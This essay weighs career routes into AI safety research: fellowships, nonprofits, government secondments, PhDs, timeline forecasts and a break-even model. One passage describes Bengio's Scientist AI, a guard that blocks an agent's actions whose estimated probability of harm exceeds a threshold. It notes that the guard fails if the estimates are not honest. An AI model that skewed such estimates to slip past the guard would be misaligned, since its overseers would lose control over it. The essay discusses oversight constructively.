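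None of these figures measures how much difference the fellowship made. Someone who beats 17 other applicants to a place would often have found a safety job anyway. Alumni surveyed in 2025 about how MATS had helped them named better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. This suggests employers value the selection about as much as the training. A fairer test would compare fellows with applicants who only just missed out, such as the 63 people MATS put on its waiting list in summer 2026. Following them for a few years would be more informative than another survey of alumni.

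### Two professors who founded nonprofits

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025. It aims to put safety ahead of "commercial imperatives" (LawZero, 2025). Bengio's team wants to build what it calls Scientist AI, a system that makes predictions about the world but has no goals and takes no actions of its own.

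One use for such a system is to guard an AI agent. Each time the agent proposes an action, the guard estimates the probability that it would cause harm and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would block an action with an estimated 3% chance of harm. This works only if the estimates are honest and accurate, because a guard that puts a dangerous action at 0.1% lets it through. A very low threshold would also block much useful work. In an interview with Fortune (2026), Bengio said that his recent research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin" about finding a technical solution.

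A university group is a poor place to build Scientist AI. The project needs many people to work on one system for years, including engineers who don't care about publishing, while PhD students each need a thesis of their own. LawZero started with 15 staff and had about 30 in 2026. Its professional managers include Sam Ramadori, the chief executive, and Catherine Saine, the vice-president of operations (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). Bengio is co-president and scientific director, so he can leave much of the administration to others.

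Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce in October 2024 and is its chief executive. The nonprofit makes free tools for examining AI models, including Monitor, which helps users see and steer what happens inside a language model, according to SCAI's *Jacob STEINHARDT*. Maintaining such software after the first paper is the main job at Transluce, but tenure committees give little credit for it.

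Yoshua Bengio and Jacob Steinhardt both kept their professorships. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio* lists him as a full professor, and Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt* lists him as both an associate professor of statistics and Transluce's chief executive. Steinhardt still runs a research group at Berkeley, so he can supervise students there, though presumably with less time for each.

Researchers who join a nonprofit instead of a university give up the chance of tenure, and junior researchers who want a doctorate have to enrol somewhere else. A nonprofit's funding can also be short-term. LawZero started with about $30 million, which Bengio said would last about 18 months (SiliconANGLE, 2025). That is until about December 2026, though LawZero planned to raise more. To keep spending $20 million a year indefinitely, it would need an endowment of about $440 million, at the 4.5% payout rate that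 universities use for named chairs.

This arrangement is also hard for a younger academic to copy. Bengio and Steinhardt had reputations that attracted donors. An assistant professor who spent two years hiring staff and raising money would use up a third of the time she has before tenure review on work her department might not count.

### How governments borrow academics

Government institutes can also recruit professors without asking them to resign from their universities. A professor on secondment works for the institute for a fixed period, often a year or two, while the university remains her employer and the institute normally reimburses it for her salary. A professor with a part-time post might spend three days a week on government work and two with her students.

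Britain's AI Security Institute has relied on part-time academics since it began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce. Yarin Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, was its first research director. Christopher Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, has also served as a research director. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets a university lend a professor to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four.

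A professor on secondment can test unreleased models without working for the company that made them. She may see results she can't publish, but she has no company shares to give her a reason to stay. Like industrial leave, secondment suits junior researchers less well, because a postdoc who spends two years on confidential evaluations has little to show a hiring committee.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise, which governments currently struggle to provide. Secondments help only temporarily, because the institute has to find a replacement when each one ends. Governments can also change an institute's work. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. The American government dropped "safety" from its own institute's name that June.

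### Few donors and few supervisors

Safety nonprofits depend on a small number of overlapping donors. In a report on hiring, MATS thanked Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, and said that without their donations it couldn't run its upcoming programmes or keep staff who were essential to the report. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) lists LawZero's early backers as Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Tallinn is also the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

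If one large donor loses money or interest, many organisations suffer at once. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its Future Fund had become one of the field's biggest donors within a few months. Some researchers never received grants the fund had promised, and the nonprofit Alignment Research Center decided to return $1.25 million.

The nonprofits are also less independent of frontier laboratories than they look. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Dustin Moskovitz, who funds most of Coefficient Giving's grants. Some evaluators criticise Anthropic while relying on this money, but readers who distrust a company's tests of its own models have some reason to check who funds the outside testers too.

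To grow, nonprofits need both money and senior people who can supervise juniors. The 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders whom MATS interviewed for the same report in late 2025 described a shortage of such supervisors. A nonprofit with money for five new researchers may have nobody with time to guide them, so it hires only those who need little guidance. Interviewees gave most weight to a reference from a safety researcher they knew. They trusted ordinary academic references less because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They also said that a three-month project is often too short to tell whether somebody can work independently.

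Few people will take responsibility for a beginner over several years, as a PhD supervisor does, but many will mentor a fellow for ten weeks. In winter 2023–24 MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows, and by 2026 it had about 100 mentors for 120. It accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for winter 2026. Kidd himself said that many people should stay in academia and get their PhD, since fellows with research experience do much better on average.

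The number of fellows is also growing faster than the number of jobs. Kidd cited an estimate that the field grows by about 25% a year, which would add 150 posts to a field of 600. MATS, one of many programmes, now runs three cohorts a year and would train 360 people annually if each had 120 fellows. The mismatch may be smaller, because people who leave the field also create vacancies and the estimate of 600 omits many academics. It would still help explain why one in five alumni in the hand count had done more than one fellowship.

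Frontier laboratories also recruit experienced staff from the organisations that can least spare them. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. A team of 40 would need 80 new people to triple, more than half of the 150 posts. Even the largest donor, Open Philanthropy, has lost people this way. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, as did Joe Carlsmith, one of its best-known researchers on AI risk.

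Nobody seems to have published staff turnover rates for safety nonprofits or the AI Security Institute, so it is unclear whether they lose people faster than universities do. Each departure does more damage to a small organisation. If two people leave a team of eight, and one of them was the only person who could supervise, the juniors may have to stop their projects. METR advertises base salaries close to the laboratories', but it can't match their total compensation because it has no shares to offer, and many other nonprofits pay much less. According to Kidd, research scientists at FAR.AI earned between $100,000 and $170,000, though he thought the figure might have gone up.

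### New demand for outside evaluators

Two developments in 2026 will probably increase competition for experienced evaluators. Illinois now has a law on outside audits of AI developers, and frontier laboratories including Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to accept embedded evaluators, who belong to an independent organisation but work inside the company.

If five laboratories each took a team of six, the teams would need 30 people who understand frontier models well enough to notice when something is missing from what the company shows them. That is more than half the number of technical researchers at the AI Security Institute, which the 2025 estimate put at 50. New fellows can run tests and read logs, but they can't easily challenge a laboratory's senior staff, so most team leaders would have to come from existing nonprofits, government institutes and universities.

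This gives professors an option similar to a secondment. A tenured expert on robustness could spend a year inside a laboratory as an evaluator and then return to her department, with no company shares to give up. The terms of access would determine whether she could publish her findings. She would also need to avoid taking a job with the company soon afterwards, or readers would question how thorough her evaluation had been.

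Public money could make independent organisations less reliant on a few donors. The National Science Foundation's X-Labs programme is for research organisations outside the usual university departments. LawZero and Transluce roughly fit that description. But the programme isn't reserved for AI safety, and the foundation's budget is uncertain.

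## The argument over choosing a university when AI advances quickly

A student who starts an American PhD in autumn 2027 will finish around 2032 and could have tenure between 2038 and 2041. Many people who work on AI safety think that is too late. Their argument against the academic path has four premises:

1. Advanced AI may arrive within years.
2. A PhD and the tenure track delay a researcher's best work.
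3. Companies don't require a PhD.
4. Influence over the models that people use lies inside the companies.

Anyone who accepts all four claims should skip the PhD and join a frontier laboratory as soon as one will hire them. The claim about dates is the most important, because a delay of a few years matters little if researchers have decades left.

### When advanced AI might arrive

Several forecasters shortened their timelines sharply in November 2026, after the release of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

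In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used those figures to revise the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's simpler methods extend recent trends in a straight line or an exponential curve and give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The group published in a hurry and warns that the modelling may contain errors.

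The Forecasting Research Institute's surveys of a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, give far later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates are conditional on it arriving before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely.

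The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 researchers in the latest round gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 round. When the question was instead about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098, and AI Impacts can't fully explain the difference.

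| Forecaster | When asked or published | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI replaces a company's human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance by 2042 |
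| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance by 2098 |

Some of the spread in dates comes from the definitions, since automating AI research is narrower than automating every occupation. But "all white-collar work" is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, and those two dates are still more than twenty years apart. The two surveys also predate METR's report. AI Impacts believes its sample includes too few people from frontier laboratories, who now publish less in the venues where it found people to invite.

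Recent AI progress has been closer to the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months is a short test, and predicting benchmark results correctly doesn't guarantee a correct prediction of when AI will replace a profession.

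Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the best case for slower progress. He compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google actually use AI, and finds that the tasks it can complete are much shorter in messy real work than on benchmarks. The length of task that AI completed 80% of the time inside OpenAI also grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI Futures Project's original scenario predicted. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't released figures of the same quality. METR studied Anthropic, so its findings and Naam's could both be true.

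Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer. That is sensible advice for a student, who has to choose a career without knowing how fast AI will advance.

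### What a PhD teaches and what it delays

Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, defend the degree as training to become a research lead, who thinks of new projects, decides which are worth pursuing and supervises others. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced mentor can often tell in one meeting that it won't work. A student who proposes an idea to a mentor every week therefore learns to judge ideas much faster than someone working alone. An engineer at a company learns more quickly than a PhD student how to run experiments, but may get little practice in choosing them.

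The essay says it takes about five years to become a research lead, so the plan looks poor if transformative AI arrives within five years and much better if it takes ten. It also admits that a PhD does little to teach students whether a result matters for safety, and that supervision varies widely in quality. The essay mainly presents the views of Gleave. His move from a Berkeley PhD to FAR.AI shows that a doctorate doesn't commit anyone to a university.

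*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* disputes the claim about learning. It argues that a student may see her supervisor once a week, that the supervisor may know little about her topic, and that she may wait months or years to find out whether a project worked. It also says academics often choose problems that nobody at the frontier needs solved, but agrees that a PhD can teach a researcher to generate and judge ideas. Both essays warn against weak supervisors, so for most applicants the choice of supervisor probably matters more than the choice between a university and a company.

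The claim that companies don't require a doctorate is mostly true. Anthropic doesn't ask for one in its alignment job advertisement, and according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, the heads of interpretability at both Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. However, Gleave and his co-authors observe that most research leads at companies seem to have PhDs. That could be because the training helps, or because people who become research leads are usually the kind who would have done a PhD anyway.

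Some defenders of universities claimed that no other system will train good researchers at scale over the next few years. One critic offered to bet that companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities would. Supporters of the bet said that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire people without PhDs and give them at least some mentoring, and that five years as a research engineer teach about as much as most doctorates. One OpenAI employee had joined without an undergraduate degree, but he warned against generalising from his case.

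The critic's bet looks better now than when he made it, because company researchers mentor so many fellows. But the number of trainees is weak evidence, since nobody knows how many become research leads and some already had PhDs when they arrived.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much the dates matter. Suppose two equally able people make different choices in 2027. One starts a PhD and does half as much useful safety work each year as a full-time researcher until autumn 2032, then m times as much as a full-time researcher. The other spends a year on a fellowship and job applications, then works at a full-time researcher's output from autumn 2028.

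By autumn 2032 the PhD has produced 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 years' worth of work and the job has produced 4. The new doctor is therefore 1.5 years behind and catches up by m − 1 each year. If safety research by people stops mattering in year T, she breaks even when

m = 1 + 1.5 / (T − 2032)

The work might stop mattering because AI does it better, because somebody has solved the problem, or because a catastrophe has happened.

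| Work stops mattering in autumn | Output without the PhD | Output with the PhD | Break-even value of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 1.5 | None |
| 2035 | 7 | 2.5 + 3m | 1.5 |
| 2040 | 12 | 2.5 + 8m | 1.19 |
| 2050 | 22 | 2.5 + 18m | 1.08 |

With an end date of 2050, the PhD is worthwhile if it makes her at least 8% more productive, which is a low bar for five years of training. With an end date of 2035, it has to make her at least 50% more productive. That could happen if the PhD lets her lead research instead of carrying out other people's ideas, but it is a lot to expect of an average programme. With an end date of 2030, the PhD can't be worthwhile because she won't have graduated by then.

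The result also depends on how much safety work she does as a student. A fellow who starts her PhD with a supervisor in the field and a project under way might manage 80% of full output. She would then have produced 4 years' worth of work by 2032, the same as the other researcher, and any m above 1 would put her ahead. A student who spends most of her time on courses and her supervisor's unrelated grant might manage 30%, and m would then have to be 1.83 for her to catch up by 2035.

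Very short timelines favour the company job less clearly than people often assume. In the model, the PhD student is slightly ahead until autumn 2029 because she starts a year earlier, but neither she nor the company researcher achieves much by then. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their forecast that the urgent task is to pause or slow AI development. A student who agrees with them has more reason to do something useful this winter than to spend a year preparing for a laboratory's interviews. The PhD is most clearly the worse choice if the end comes between about 2030 and 2035.

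A student who doesn't know the date can average over several. If 2030, 2035 and 2050 are equally likely, the break-even value of m is 1.17. 2050 has a large influence on the result because it allows many more years of work.

In that average, a year of work in 2045 is worth as much as one in 2029. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, argued in 2022 that people focus too much on the timeline they consider most likely. He reasoned that if there is little hope when AI comes quickly, effort may do more good in the futures where it comes slowly. Others replied that far more people will be working on the problem by then, so each person's work will matter less. They suggested that work loses between two thirds and nine tenths of its value for every decade of delay. Under those discounts, the break-even value for an end date of 2050 rises from 1.08 to between 1.22 and 1.44. A student who expects the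 end in 2050 and accepts the steepest discount therefore needs almost as large a benefit from the PhD as one who expects it in 2035.

In *The newsletter at a glance*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, reject the idea of a single end date. They argue that no level of AI capability will have sudden effects on the world. If they are right, T is decades away for most kinds of safety research and the delay hardly matters.

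### Students, luck and the chance to leave

The model counts only the researcher's own work, and David Krueger thinks this leaves out the main benefit of a university, which is training other researchers. In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), he explained why he accepted a tenure-track job at Cambridge. He estimated that a professor could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for someone in industry. Those researchers would train others in turn. He also wrote that all the technical research he could imagine doing himself would make only a marginal difference.

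Krueger called this a quick estimate. It is high for an ordinary professor, who would graduate two or three PhD students in that time at the median rate of 0.45 a year. Krueger may have been counting people who weren't PhD students.

Even the median rate of 0.45 graduates a year adds up given enough time. Suppose the student who starts in 2027 becomes a professor in 2032 and her first students graduate in 2039. By 2050 she will have about five graduates, who will have done roughly 27 years of work between them. If a third of that work wouldn't have happened without her, she will have added the equivalent of nine years of full output, which is like adding 0.5 to m. If the end comes in 2035, none of her students will have graduated.

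Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, disagreed with the post about how important the estimate was. He expected the field to grow more through good research that gives other people something to work on, since new researchers can get mentoring from ordinary PhD programmes. He also thought he would do better and faster research in industry, and that early research matters more than later research. His argument is strongest for someone who already has a clear agenda, and Krueger conceded that having one is a good reason to focus on direct research.

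Another reply was that tenure-track jobs at top universities are very hard to get. Krueger had been ready to move anywhere and would have accepted a university outside the top 50, though probably not one outside the top 100. A candidate who fails can usually still become a company researcher, a year or two later than if she had gone directly. Estimates of what her students would contribute should therefore be discounted by the chance that she never becomes a professor, but estimates of her own work needn't be.

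The chance to leave early makes the PhD much less risky. In the model, a student who quits in autumn 2029 and goes straight into a full-time research job loses nothing, because both people have produced one year's worth of work by then. She loses half a year's worth of work for each further year she stays. She can therefore start a PhD, watch how AI develops for two years and then decide whether to continue. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives a first-hand account of roughly this approach. Its writer decided before starting that he would later reconsider, and he left when he no longer believed in the impact of his work. He adds that many students who should quit don't, because leaving feels like failure, so the option is worth less in practice than in the model.

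A PhD may also increase the number of people working on AI safety. A safety nonprofit that rejects one applicant will usually hire another who cares about safety, but a student who wants to work on safety may take a PhD place that would otherwise go to someone with no interest in the subject. Her stipend also adds funding to the field, and few other funders will pay a beginner to do research for five years.

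Personal preferences also decide many cases. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, Rowan Zellers writes that he turned down all of his faculty offers mainly because he thought OpenAI was the best place for the work he cared about and because he and his partner wanted to live in San Francisco. Zellers was not choosing a safety job, but similar considerations can affect safety researchers. Krueger's reasons for choosing academia included disliking coding and not wanting a boss.

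### What has changed since Krueger and Gleave wrote

Both arguments date from before 2025, when AI timelines were longer. In 2021 Krueger thought academia was clearly the better choice if AI took more than 5 to 10 years. He agreed with a reader that the range would be more like 10 to 15 years for someone just starting a PhD, which means 2037 to 2042 for a student who begins in 2027. By that standard, the timelines of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are still long enough to favor a university for her, but the AI Futures Project's are too short.

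In 2022 Krueger had the impression that large models were clumsy to work with even inside a company. A DeepMind employee told him that this was mostly false, and Krueger's impression has become less plausible now that company researchers can hand much of their coding to agents. Krueger had also assumed that managers direct the large group projects that companies favour. The employee agreed that the projects were large but said that managers mostly didn't direct them.

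Krueger has kept a university post but changed how he uses it. He moved from Cambridge to Montreal in 2024, and CIFAR's *David Krueger* describes him as an assistant professor who combines technical research with education, outreach, governance and advocacy. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit to inform the public about the dangers of AI. On the podcast For Humanity, he argued that research alone won't save us and explained why he believes we have less than five years to change course.

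Krueger thinks there are less than five years left, which is too short for the growth in researchers he emphasised in 2021, since a student he recruits now would barely graduate. His other argument from 2021, that a professorship is a good platform for advocacy, has held up better. He wrote that technology companies tolerate little outspoken criticism and that many academics distrust people who work for them. Even Shah, who disagreed with much of the post, found this the most persuasive argument for academia. But it applies mainly to people who are already professors, because a student who shares Krueger's timeline won't become one in time.

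### Influence from inside a company

The claim that people inside the companies have more influence would still favour joining one if transformative AI took thirty years to arrive. A reader suggested to Krueger that someone on the project that ends up building transformative AI has more influence than an academic outside it. Krueger agreed, but said it is hard to know in advance which project that will be.

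Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, argued in his public response to METR's report that most research now happens within frontier laboratories, so outside observers and policymakers struggle to tell how fast AI is improving (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He has an interest in saying so, but events support him. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

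An insider can also act on what she knows, by building a safeguard herself or arguing with the people who decide whether to launch. If the safeguard is cheap and works, competitors may copy it. Anthropic published the first policy tying a company's safety measures to its models' capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. But the idea came largely from the nonprofit that is now METR, so outsiders influenced these policies too.

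Critics of working at a laboratory doubt that a new employee gets much of this influence. The most sensitive information goes to senior staff, and an employee who raises an alarm publicly can probably do it only once. The critics also say that companies use safety research to sell products. Training on human feedback, for example, made chatbots better behaved and far more marketable. A researcher who joins to make models safer may therefore help the company build its next model sooner.

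Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes employees who would rather be doing anything else but stay because they believe that, without them, AI will kill us. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, stopped believing this kind of argument and resigned in September 2026, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post got well over a hundred million views, more public attention than a professor's criticism usually gets, and people listened partly because he had worked at AI companies himself.

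The value of a company job therefore depends on the role. Someone who will lead a team that tests models before release has a strong case for taking the job, and so does a researcher whose question needs the company's own training data. A junior researcher who would otherwise do similar work on open-weight models gives up more than she gains in influence, though she may still want the salary.

### Independence from the companies

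Bharat Chandar of Stanford and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas have both watched colleagues leave for AI companies. They call the result the "Silicon Tower", a concentration of expertise, and the power it brings, in a few firms. They chose to stay in universities because they fear that the rest of society will lack the knowledge to govern what those firms build.

If they are right that company models are months ahead of the public ones, the professors who stay at universities understand the latest systems less well each year. A government may then have to choose between advisers who know the technology and advisers who have no stake in it.

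METR's study shows that outsiders can, up to a point, have access to unreleased results and still reach their own conclusions. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from the public report, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder for others to check, and said that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, a right that an employee writing the same report would normally not have.

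Much useful criticism is possible without secret information. In May 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues asked whether Google's AI agents had really built an operating system for $916. A Google employee could have asked the same question internally, but readers would have had less reason to believe a favourable answer.

University researchers can also take positions that no company would pay for. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Liron Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries more about a handful of companies controlling extremely powerful AI than about AI escaping control. Most safety researchers would disagree with him, and he may well be wrong, but a frontier laboratory could hardly employ someone with this view on its alignment team.

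The same freedom helps academics who advise governments, because a minister deciding how strictly to regulate OpenAI would have to discount advice from anyone who owns OpenAI shares. Krueger was a research director on the founding team of Britain's AI Security Institute in 2023, and Casper recently spent a research residency there. Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, which dozens of governments backed.

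A professorship doesn't guarantee independence, because consulting fees, company credits and the hope of a company job all create conflicts of interest. Governments and journals can ask professors to declare company income and free access, but they can't easily tell who hopes to be hired.
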